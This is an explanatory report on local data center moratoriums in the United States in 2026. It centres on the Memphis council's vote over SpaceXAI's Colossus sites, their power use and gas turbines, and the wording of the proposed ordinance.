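# The Memphis data center moratorium of 2026 and how it compared with other local pauses in the United States

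## What a data center moratorium is and how widely they had spread by 2026

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs its largest AI computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee. On October 20, 2026, the city council split 6-6 on a proposal to pause approvals of new data centers for at least a year, and the tie defeated it. The council then voted 7-5 for a 135-day pause, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

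A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with the power, cooling and backup equipment they need. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026), published by the rural news outlet the Daily Yonder, explained that metropolitan areas have long hosted data centers for cloud services, but that the campuses now being built for artificial intelligence take much more land, electricity and water. Deseret News (2026) reported that about 3,000 data centers were operating nationwide and some 700 more were under construction. It also cited University of Utah researchers who found that average capacity per facility had more than quadrupled in a decade. The industry calls the biggest ones "hyperscale", a term with no fixed meaning. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in New York State, uses it for sites with at least 5,000 servers. Deseret News sets the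 threshold at 100 megawatts (MW) of electric power, roughly the average draw of 80,000 American homes.

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development, usually while officials write rules for it. A ban has no end date. Headlines often use the two words interchangeably, which makes moratoriums hard to count.

### How a local government controls building

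American cities and counties control construction mainly through zoning. A zoning code divides the territory into districts and lists what owners may do with their land in each one. The code of Larimer County, Colorado, is typical. It also sets development standards, and it applies only outside incorporated cities and towns, which have their own codes.

A developer therefore starts by checking whether the parcel's zoning district allows the use. Some districts allow it by right, which means staff check the project against written standards and elected officials never vote on it. Others require a special use permit (called a "conditional use" permit in some places), which a board grants or refuses case by case, generally after a public hearing. If the district doesn't allow the use at all, the developer has to ask the council to rezone the land, and the council has wide discretion to refuse.

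The next step is the site plan, a set of drawings that fixes where the buildings, roads, drainage and outdoor equipment will go. Planning staff or an appointed commission reviews it. The last step is the building permit, which the law requires before a developer breaks ground. Inspectors check the construction drawings against the building, fire and electrical codes.

Many zoning codes predate large data centers and have no category for them, so staff have to fit each application into the closest existing one, such as warehouse or light industry. If that category is by-right, a campus that draws as much power as a small city can go forward without a vote. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia among the local governments that have moved data centers from by-right use to special permits, with site assessments,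 noise studies and hearings. Warrenton, Virginia, went further and removed data centers from its permitted uses, which amounts to a ban in the areas affected.

### What a moratorium interrupts, and why officials want one

A moratorium leaves the zoning code unchanged but suspends its operation for one kind of building. Depending on its wording, it may block only new applications or also freeze those already filed. Greenwood reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, may not accept rezoning or building-permit applications that would let anyone build, expand or operate a data center. In Clay County, Florida, the planning commission confirmed that the county cannot approve applications already on file while its moratorium is in effect, according to *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026).

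Local governments pause data center development because writing new rules takes months, and the old rules apply until the new ones pass. Staff have to study the subject and draft an ordinance, a planning commission has to hear it, and the council has to debate it and vote. Without a pause, developers who learn that stricter rules are coming have a reason to file early. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August 2026. Greenwood reported that on November 9, with the pause close to ending, the council argued over the draft rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission.

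Officials tend to describe these pauses as time for study. "I am glad we are taking the time," the Colorado county commissioner Rachel Zenzinger said in May, according to News From The States, listing electricity, water, telecommunications and roads as things to examine first. *The Rack Report* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, calls the measures regulatory "time-outs". *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends at least 180 days, on the grounds that a shorter pause gives residents too little time to hear about the issue and take part.

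The main limit on which projects a moratorium can cover is the doctrine of vested rights, which protects a developer from rules that a government adopts after the developer has applied for a project or won approval for it. State laws differ widely on when this protection begins. In some states, a complete application is enough. In many others, the developer must already hold a permit and have begun work or spent substantial money in reliance on it.

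A company might apply for a building permit in March, a month before the council adopts a moratorium. If its rights vest on application, the city must keep processing the request under the March rules. If they vest later, the moratorium can stop the project even though the company has bought the land and paid its engineers. Councils often write exemptions for approved projects into a moratorium, which avoids a lawsuit they would probably lose.

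State law also governs the pause itself. California lets cities adopt an urgency moratorium for 45 days and extend it to a total of roughly two years. Most states, Adhikari writes, require a moratorium to have a time limit and a connection to active planning work, and courts grow skeptical when a pause looks like an indefinite ban, even if it includes a study. Some moratoriums have already ended after legal challenges. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued. Hill County, Texas, rescinded one when faced with a $100 million suit, and a court reportedly invalidated the one-year pause in Imperial County, California.

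A moratorium is supposed to end once regulations are in place, and Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing them. Other governments extend theirs, and a few turn them into bans. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent citywide ban with 88% of the vote.

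Adhikari argues that many so-called moratoriums are starting to look like bans with a temporary label. Her figures support this only modestly. She found 25 jurisdictions that had extended a pause in 2026, against 270 that had adopted one. But most of the 2026 pauses were still in their first term when she counted, so it was early to tell. In the August 5 E&E News article *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) judged that most local moratoriums were designed as pauses while officials wrote development standards.

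### How many there were

Aton also reported that most states by then had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Two weeks later, Wittenberg (2026), *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'*, reported in the same outlet that the number of moratoriums had "exploded". The total is hard to count because nobody collects these laws centrally, and the United States has about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships that might pass one.

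Several organizations track data center moratoriums. The firm Interconnected Capital runs a tracker that Deseret News and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* both used. The National League of Cities, an association of city governments, released its own tracker, which Route Fifty covered in *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*. GatherGov, Adhikari's employer, sells monitoring of local government meetings to developers and other customers. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* relies on the news outlet Heatmap, and Tilton relies on FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center development. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) and Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) give further totals.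 Bommarito (2026) published a dataset of the moratoriums' legal texts in *Moratorium Nation*.

| 2026 | Count | Who reported it | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 69 | Interconnected Capital, in Tom's Hardware | A jurisdiction with a pause or ban at any stage: 50 active, 4 permanent, the others proposed, expired or in preparation |
| April | 222 | Bommarito | A moratorium text, including those on solar, wind, batteries and cryptocurrency mining; 148 in force |
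| June | over 300 | Chang | A temporary or permanent ban since 2023 |
| August | at least 76 | National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | A local government that attempted a moratorium or ban, successfully in most cases |
| August | over 530 | Heatmap, in Georgetown Climate Center | An enacted local law that bans or restricts data centers |
| August | nearly 700 | FracTracker, in Tilton | A local measure of any restrictive kind, including zoning updates; 84% enacted |
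| September | 632 | GatherGov, in Adhikari | A jurisdiction where officials took a formal step, from ordering a staff study upward |
| October | nearly 500 | Scripps News | A town, city or county that passed a moratorium or ban |

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing attempts with enactments. GatherGov's headline, "632 Jurisdictions Hit Pause," is the clearest example. Only 295 of those places had adopted or extended a moratorium. The rest had an ordinance under consideration (120) or had told staff or lawyers to study one (232). These figures total 647, so some jurisdictions probably appear at more than one stage. GatherGov used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to sort the meeting records into stages, and it has a commercial interest in the trend looking large. Adhikari says that a staff study led to adoption more often than not, so 632 is a fair measure of how many governments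 were heading toward a pause, though it overstates how many had one.

Expired laws also make the totals harder to interpret. Deseret News described all 69 entries in the Interconnected Capital tracker as active moratoriums, but Tom's Hardware counted only 54 of them as active pauses or permanent bans. By April, 50 of the 222 texts in Bommarito's dataset had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

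The counts also differ in what they include. Heatmap counted laws, while Scripps counted communities, and one community can pass several laws. Rio Grande County, Colorado, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium and an outright ban on hyperscale facilities in a single action. FracTracker's list includes zoning changes that may not pause anything. If 84% of its entries are enacted, that implies somewhat fewer than 590 enacted measures, close to Heatmap's figure, which also covers restrictions short of a ban.

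The low counts of moratoriums mostly reflect limited searches. The National League of Cities found 76 attempts nationwide when, as Route Fifty pointed out, Georgia Tech researchers had found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. The League's list of permanent bans had three entries and omitted San Marcos, Texas, whose council had voted 4-3 in June to make data centers ineligible in every zoning district, possibly because the League classified that measure as zoning. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported "at least 100" localities in late July, which was true but probably half the actual number or less.

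GatherGov's 295 adoptions in September still fall well short of the nearly 500 that Scripps reported in October. Some of the difference may arise because Scripps included bans and reported a month later. GatherGov also started its count in January 2026, but that can't explain much, since Chang reports that governments enacted the vast majority of these laws in 2026. Coverage is a more likely explanation. GatherGov follows a little over 9,000 cities and counties, and it would probably miss small townships, which control zoning in much of the Northeast and Midwest. Between 300 and 500 local governments, or about one in a hundred, had probably enacted a pause or a ban by October 2026. Those laws may have held up very little construction, judging by one Tom's Hardware headline, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

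### How fast they spread

The sources agree that moratoriums spread quickly. Bommarito's dataset begins in 2018 with a handful in Washington State, where communities were reacting to cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centers, are warehouses full of computers that use a lot of power. It records almost no others until 2023. Adoptions accelerated sharply in 2025 and surged in early 2026, which Bommarito attributes to data center campuses arriving in places with no zoning rules for them. The dataset also covers pauses on solar farms, wind farms and battery storage, so its totals overstate the number aimed at data centers, but the timing of the surge fits the other evidence. The Interconnected Capital tracker had 8 entries in May 2025 and 78 a year later. GatherGov found the phrase "data center moratorium" almost nowhere in local meeting records in mid-2025, more than 100 times a month in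 early 2026, and more than 800 times a month by that summer.

Moratoriums spread partly by copying. In 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions where Adhikari found any discussion of a moratorium, the record cites another government's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. El Monte, California, used the 45-day ordinance of neighboring Montebello as a template, and residents of Clinton, Iowa, cited Denver's. Copying is easy because the ordinance text already exists, and a neighboring county's example is a strong argument at a public hearing. Florida went from almost no discussion to 37 jurisdictions in a formal process within months, many of them adjacent to one another. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans that local governments in the state had passed or proposed between June and late October.

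*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) observed that governments increasingly also act before anyone has proposed a project. Larimer County has extended its moratorium twice, to February 2027, and says it has received no site-specific data center application.

### Who adopts them, and what the public thinks

Georgia ranks first in Adhikari's list of states by number of jurisdictions in a formal process, with 45, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. The list includes both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states.

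Within states, the pauses cluster in and around cities. Tilton found that only 25% of the nearly 700 measures in the FracTracker data came from rural areas, although developers plan two-thirds of new facilities there. She suggests this is partly because metropolitan areas have had data centers for longer. The Colorado Municipal League's *Data Centers* cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which 97.5% of 4,283 data centers were in metropolitan areas or around smaller cities. Rural opponents also have fewer local newspapers to report developers' plans. Still, only about one in seven Americans lives in a rural county, so a quarter of the measures is a large share relative to population, though small relative to the construction planned there.

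Like the council votes, opinion surveys show resistance to data centers. In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults conducted between July 20 and August 9, 2026, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*. The share was 68% among Democrats and Democratic leaners and 54% among Republicans and Republican leaners. Half of all respondents thought data centers were mostly bad for household energy costs, and 54% thought they were mostly bad for the environment. Adhikari cites Ipsos surveys in which opposition to a nearby data center rose from about half of Americans in late 2025 to roughly 70% within months. The Pew and Ipsos results don't conflict, because Pew asked about discomfort and Ipsos asked about opposition, and neither question measures support for a moratorium.

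### States, Congress and the ballot

State legislatures were slower than cities and counties to pause data center construction, but they became somewhat less eager to attract it. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group. About 98 of the 308 bills he reviewed from the preceding few years created or increased incentives for data centers, compared with about 54 of 473 in the 2026 sessions.

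By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had considered a statewide moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The bills varied widely in scope. Virginia's would have covered data centers from 1 MW, while Oklahoma's and Minnesota's started at 100 MW. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, a pause until November 2027 on facilities above 20 MW. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. She said she supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with strong local backing at a former mill in the town of Jay.

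New York became the first state with a moratorium in force. On June 4 its legislature passed a one-year pause, down from three years in the original bill, for data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill also ordered an environmental impact report, due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, which was at least six months after the pause would have ended. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 MW for up to a year, while the state's environmental agency works out what rules it needs. City moratoriums usually withhold zoning approvals or building permits instead.

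Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced legislation in March for a national pause. According to Brookings, it would cover AI data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", which makes it far more open-ended than any pause a city could safely adopt. The proposal has gained little support, partly because members of both parties worry about falling behind China. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium too.

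Voters had a more direct say in 2026. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states. By November the total had reached at least 50 in 13 states, with 41 scheduled for the November 3 election. Greenwood reports that voters had decided 47 by November 4, and that 46 of the results favored tighter controls, meaning that voters either approved a restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged development. These results overstate national opposition, since such questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, but they are still a relevant warning for council members thinking about the next election.

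Three days after the vote, Mayor Lauren McLean of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers", although the city had no applications for one. The city council approved the moratorium on November 10, and it took effect immediately.

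## What SpaceXAI built in Memphis and why the country was watching

Memphis took up its pause two years after its first large data center opened, when a second was running and more buildings were going up along the Mississippi state line, whereas Boise acted before any had arrived. Much of Memphis's trouble with SpaceXAI comes from how quickly the company built and how little it told local officials.

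### From the Electrolux factory to the state line

xAI, as the company was then called, came to Memphis in 2024. It moved into a closed Electrolux appliance factory in the southwest of the city, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that freedmen founded in 1863. According to Word In Black, a news outlet that covers Black communities, the city had no real regulations for data centers at the time, and the site already had industrial zoning. xAI therefore didn't need the council to rezone anything. West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* quotes Councilwoman Rhonda Logan as saying that Musk could come to Memphis only because of the zoning: he saw industrial land, bought it and built. (In fact xAI leased the factory at first. A SpaceX affiliate later bought it for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis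 data center for AI projects* (2026).)

The first phase took about four months to build. *Colossus 1* (2026), a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By September 2, 131 days later, the building held about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. That was slightly shorter than the pause the council adopted two years later. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the build at 122 days and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "superhuman". xAI kept adding chips until July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the total cost at $12.9 billion.

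By then the company had started work on Colossus 2 in Whitehaven, at the southern edge of Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began there in February 2025, beside an existing building, and the first cluster of computers was working around October. On December 30, 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI had bought a third building, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed in Southaven, Mississippi, next to Colossus 2. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves (2026) described the Southaven project as a $20 billion investment and the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. In the same announcement, Musk praised the "insane execution speed" of his company and the state.

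The fourth data center, which the company calls Minihard, surprised the council. *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026) reported on July 30 that Musk appeared to have acknowledged it. (Wittenberg later dated the announcement to about two weeks before the August 18 council meeting, but it was closer to three.) Councilman JB Smiley Jr. said he learned from social media that the company was already building on land it owned. He proposed the moratorium as a result, and told the August meeting that "the community and residents did not know" either.

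The building had been visible from above for some time. Epoch AI's satellite image of June 15 shows a third building at the Colossus 2 campus with half its roof on. This was probably Minihard, since the company had bought the other two buildings rather than building them. By-right zoning lets a project of this size get that far without the council hearing of it, and many of the pauses elsewhere were meant to prevent this.

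According to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven*, SpaceXAI also plans to build a data center on land it bought from the city of Southaven. The data center would join three others nearby.

### Which sites are in Memphis and which in Mississippi

Reports differ on how many data centers SpaceXAI has in Memphis, mainly because "Colossus 2" can mean one building or a whole campus that crosses the state line. Epoch AI uses the name for three numbered buildings. Others use it for the Whitehaven site alone, and an article that traeai reposted puts Colossus 2 in Southaven. The company also calls the original Whitehaven building Macrohard, a play on Microsoft, and the Southaven building MACROHARDRR, which some people write as "Macroharder".

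The buildings on the state line are close together. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *xAI*, puts Minihard on Tulane Road, about a quarter of a mile from Macrohard and just over half a mile from MACROHARDRR. Minihard is therefore the "fourth Memphis data center" if the count covers the metropolitan area, but the third within the city limits.

| Site | Location | First public sign | Computing power |
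|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Southwest Memphis | Construction, April 2024 | 340 MW, as Epoch AI estimates |
| Macrohard (the original Colossus 2) | Whitehaven, Memphis | Land clearing, February 2025 | 946 MW for the Colossus 2 campus, as Epoch AI estimates |
| MACROHARDRR | Southaven, Mississippi | Purchase, December 2025 | Probably part of the same 946 MW |
| Minihard | Memphis, near Macrohard | Musk's acknowledgment, July 2026 | Under construction |
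| Unnamed | Southaven, Mississippi | Purchase of city land | Planned |

The state line limits the moratorium's reach, because Memphis has no say over land use in Southaven. Even if the council stopped every new data center in the city, SpaceXAI could still build a few hundred yards to the south, where it already owns a data center, a power plant and land for more.

### How much power the sites use

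Epoch AI estimates "IT power", the electricity that goes to the computing equipment, so the sites' full demand, including cooling, is higher. Colossus 1 has been at 340 MW since late 2025. Anthropic, the AI company that now rents all of it, gave a similar figure, more than 300 MW, when it announced the deal in May 2026.

SpaceX gave figures for Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 MW, a second with the same number of newer processors and 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 MW. The total is at least 830 MW. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and turbines on site that the expansion was in place by mid-June. It estimates the total at 946 MW and expects about 1,530 MW early in 2027, when the third building should be finished.

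The figures for Minihard are less certain. Basenor's *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs* (2026), a vendor's blog post about a company presentation, says it will hold roughly 220,000 processors. At the rate in the S-1, they would need about 440 MW, more than all of Colossus 1.

State Representative Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown and lives three miles from Colossus 1, wrote in an op-ed supporting the moratorium that Colossus 1 needs over 300 MW and that the three other data centers bring the total to 2 GW. His first figure matches Epoch AI's. The second is close to what Musk promised when he bought the Southaven building, so it fairly describes the company's plans, but the sites were running at about 1.3 GW in the summer of 2026.

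That was already nearly all of the company's computing. On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" at the end of June, up from 400 MW a year earlier. SpaceX calculates this figure by multiplying the number of installed processors by the power each one draws, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's two estimates add up to about nine-tenths of the 1.4 GW.

### The 3-gigawatt and 13-gigawatt targets

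Two days after the council vote, *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* (Cardozo, 2026) reported in the bilingual newspaper La Prensa Latina that Musk was working to expand computing capacity "in the Memphis area" to about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and to 13 GW or more by the end of 2027. The numbers are right, but Musk was talking about capacity across all of SpaceX.

On the August call, Musk said SpaceX expected to have over 2 GW of compute at the end of 2026, and that the total a year later might be closer to 10 GW than to 5. He raised both targets on another call on October 20, the day of the Memphis vote. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), he expected "roughly 3 gigawatts" at the end of 2026, perhaps 2.5 to 3, and said he would be surprised by less than 13 GW at the end of 2027. The company had 1.7 GW on September 30.

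Most of the new capacity will have to go outside the Memphis area. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) found 3.6 GW under construction at several sites, some of them new, and identified more than 9 GW of possible capacity in all. They think 13 GW is achievable. Epoch AI's projections for the Memphis area come to about 1.9 GW in early 2027. The area could grow beyond that, given the land in Southaven, but 13 GW would be roughly seven times the buildout now projected there.

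### The gas turbines

SpaceXAI's most serious dispute in the area is over how it generates electricity. A grid connection for a site this large can take years. Rather than wait, the company installed dozens of gas turbines at Colossus 1 without a permit, which led to protests and a lawsuit, Word In Black reports. It obtained a permit in July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, appealed.

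For Colossus 2, the company put the turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from the computers they power. Epoch AI suggests that it may have done this to get faster approval. In April 2026 the NAACP, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued the company and its subsidiary MZX Tech. According to Gizmodo, the NAACP alleges that the company illegally operated 27 turbines at Southaven without an air permit. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have slowed the company, which reportedly added 19 more turbines between late March and early May.

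SpaceX's S-1 showed how much the company relied on this equipment. The Decoder reported from the filing that SpaceX planned to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile units. SpaceX acknowledged to investors that an injunction or a revoked permit could hurt its AI business. The Decoder also wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already found that the turbines violated federal law.

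The Justice Department nonetheless intervened on the company's side, which Word In Black reported under the headline "DOJ Defends xAI in Lawsuit Over Memphis Power Plant". Its position is hard to reconcile with the EPA finding, unless the department was arguing about something other than whether the turbines needed permits.

Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis* reported that by early August the company had begun to remove turbines from Colossus 2. The Russian technology site ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, put the number at 69 temporary turbines, far more than the 27 in the original complaint. But its headline added that the company would replace them with turbines of exactly the same kind. If so, the change may settle the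 legal question of permits but do much less for people who live downwind.

The Memphis council had no power to fix any of this. The Southaven turbines are in another state, and air permits aren't a zoning matter. "The only thing that we can do is land use," Logan said at the October meeting.

### Noise and water

Council Chairwoman Jana Swearengen-Washington, one of the moratorium's sponsors, said the city owed residents "a full review of noise, environmental impact, and infrastructure strain." The complaints about noise and water probably apply to different sites, because the company cools its two campuses differently.

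Colossus 2 relies on air for cooling. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers there in September 2025, and SpaceXAI has since added several arrays of large fans that cool the equipment without evaporating water. Fans on that scale are loud, and so are gas turbines. Memphis wanted time to write rules that would address noise and require buffer zones between data centers and homes.

At Colossus 1, by contrast, the company replaced its air-cooled chillers between September 2025 and February 2026 with cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Pearson wrote that the site needs "millions of gallons of fresh drinking water to cool", but he didn't say over what period, so the figure is hard to compare with the city's supply. The change of equipment does support his general point that the site's cooling depends on water.

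SpaceXAI planned to address this with a recycling plant that would clean wastewater for use in cooling, leaving more drinking water for the city. E&E News reported in May 2026 that the project had stalled. In August, when the moratorium came up, the Daily Memphian ran the headline "SpaceXAI once again said it will restart work on water plant". The company had made that promise before, which may be why its word no longer satisfied everyone on the council. Until the plant opens, Colossus 1 has the more water-intensive kind of cooling without the recycled water meant to offset it.

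### What Memphis gets in return

The clearest benefit to the neighborhoods is tax money. Under an agreement with the city, 25% of the tax revenue from Colossus goes to communities within five miles of the site. West Kentucky Star reports that this came to $3.3 million in fiscal year 2026, and that the city proposed dividing it among nine projects. The largest amount, $1.4 million, would go to home repairs and other housing help, and $500,000 would pay workers to clean up the neighborhood. If $3.3 million is the full 25%, the site generated roughly $13 million in tax revenue.

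That is a significant sum for a few neighborhoods but very little next to what the site earns. StorageNewsletter reports that Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 is worth $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, the neighborhoods' share for the whole year equals about two hours of rent. The lease began only around the end of the fiscal year, so the comparison applies more to future years than to 2026. Still, the gap gives the council a reason to ask for better terms before approving anything else, and a pause would give it time to negotiate.

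The gain in jobs is harder to estimate. Governor Reeves promised "amazing opportunities" for DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, and building at this speed clearly takes a lot of labor, though some of it comes from outside. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that SpaceX was offering employees a 20% premium to spend six weeks working in Memphis or Southaven. Data centers generally employ far fewer people once construction ends. At the October meeting, Johnathan Isom, cofounder of the community group Young Minds United, said he recognized the promise of jobs and investment but wanted the risks to air, water and electricity studied first.

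The local Chamber of Commerce, which had helped bring Musk to Memphis, urged the council to vote against the moratorium. SpaceXAI has mostly responded to its critics by promising to remove the temporary turbines and resume work on the water plant. It has had limited contact with the city's leaders. Mayor Paul Young said after the vote that he had met senior SpaceXAI representatives but never Musk.

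### Why the vote drew national coverage

CNN and CBS News both covered the Memphis vote, even though hundreds of communities had already adopted a pause by October. SpaceXAI's existing data centers in Memphis are all in industrial districts and were unlikely to be affected by the proposal, according to Hardiman in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium*.

Musk is an obvious reason for the national attention, but his fame is hard to separate from the scale of what he built. His name runs through the coverage. The headline on Wittenberg's August story described Memphis as the city that Musk's xAI calls "home", and CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) introduced it as a data center "hotspot" driven by his company. Memphis is a hotspot because SpaceXAI put more than a gigawatt of computing in and around it within about two years. A single small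 Musk data center would probably have attracted much less interest.

CNN instead stressed the disorder surrounding the proposal. Gainor (2026), in *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos*, previewed the vote on the morning of October 20. That night Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, opened their report with the protests, calls to police and fist fight at City Hall two weeks earlier. The disorder surely made the story bigger, but it can't be the main reason for the attention, because E&E News had covered the proposal in August, when it passed its first reading unanimously and met little resistance.

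Colossus's role in training Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, seems to have been a minor reason for the national attention. The company built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but by the time of the vote Anthropic was using all of it, and SpaceXAI was sharing Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The sites had become important to the AI industry as rented computing. SpaceX told investors that new agreements for access to them brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. That revenue was a reason for the business press to follow Memphis, but neither CNN nor CBS led with it.

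The pollution case probably mattered more, though indirectly. National outlets wrote about the turbines in the spring, when the NAACP sued and SpaceX filed to go public, so many readers already associated Memphis with Musk's company and its fight over gas turbines. An election was also approaching. Councilmember Jerri Green, another sponsor of the moratorium, was the Democratic candidate for governor of Tennessee, and Pearson was running for Congress.

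Memphis already had data centers on a very large scale, unlike most of the hundreds of other places considering a pause, which were trying to keep large ones out or at least have rules ready before they came. Memphis had lived with them for two years and collected tax revenue from them, yet its council voted unanimously at the first reading to stop approving more. *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026), in the construction trade magazine Building Design+Construction, described the city as a data center hotspot that "taps the brakes amid public opposition". Developers elsewhere often point to the benefits that earlier host cities have enjoyed, and that argument is harder to make when one of the best-known host cities wants a pause.

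## What the August 2026 Memphis ordinance would have done

The ordinance the Memphis City Council took up on August 18 would have stopped the city from approving new data centers for one year while officials wrote rules for them. The Memphis Flyer, a weekly newspaper, reported that the council had never considered such a pause.

### What the city would have stopped doing

Working from a copy of the ordinance, Hardiman reported in *Council committee passes data center pause* that it would block building permits and site plans for new data centers in the city. The ordinance's title was broader. Its opening, quoted in the 512 Pixels blog post *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*, declares a temporary moratorium on the "acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of permits for zoning, land use, building and "other associated infrastructure".

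If the city only stopped issuing permits, a developer could still apply in the second month, have staff review its plans, and be first in line when the pause ended. It might also argue that its application entitled it to the old rules. Under the title's wording, the city couldn't accept new applications, and staff would have to stop work on any already filed. The title is probably a better guide than Hardiman's one-sentence summary, since it comes from the ordinance itself.

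The ordinance would not have taken effect in August, because a Memphis ordinance needs three readings. The deciding vote came nine weeks after the first, which gave developers plenty of warning. xAI had needed about twice that long to build the first phase of Colossus 1.

Dries (2026) reported in *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* that the year was for writing data center rules into the Unified Development Code, which contains the zoning and subdivision rules that the city shares with Shelby County. Both governments adopted the code in August 2010, but it can be changed either as a whole or for the city alone. For example, one Memphis City Council agenda lists an ordinance to revise the code's rules on jails and prisons only within the city. The council could therefore have regulated data centers without the county's agreement, but a developer could then have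 built under the old rules on county land just outside the city limits, where the pause wouldn't have applied either. At the second reading on September 1, Sarah Houston, who directs the environmental group Protect Our Aquifer, asked for a joint city-county ordinance and acknowledged that it would take time, the Memphis Flyer reported.

Under the code, much smaller projects already need a council vote. A 2026 Memphis City Council agenda, for example, lists a special use permit request for a childcare center on Millbrook Avenue. SpaceXAI needed no such vote to put hundreds of megawatts of computing on industrial land. The simplest reform would have been to require the same permit for data centers, and the council could probably have drafted that rule in much less than a year. Standards for noise, water and distance from homes would have taken longer.

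The council's attorney, Allan Wade, treated the year as a maximum. He told members on September 1 that they wouldn't need the moratorium once they had rules in place, and added, "You can't continue a moratorium indefinitely."

### What counted as a data center

According to the Memphis Flyer, the ordinance defined a data center as any building, structure, campus or facility "primarily designed" to hold or run servers, storage, networking or telecommunications equipment, or other electronics that handle digital information. The definition also included cooling systems, backup generators, substations, batteries, mechanical equipment and "supporting infrastructure".

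The Memphis ordinance defined the data centers it would have paused, which made it more carefully drafted than most moratoriums. Of the 348 moratorium texts that *Moratorium Nation* analyzed in detail, including those on solar, wind and battery projects, 59% didn't define the use they were pausing. But the Memphis definition had no minimum size. Savannah, Georgia, wrote its moratorium for data centers of 10 MW or more, and Little Rock, Arkansas, separately defines hyperscale data centers, which include any that occupy more than 250,000 square feet.

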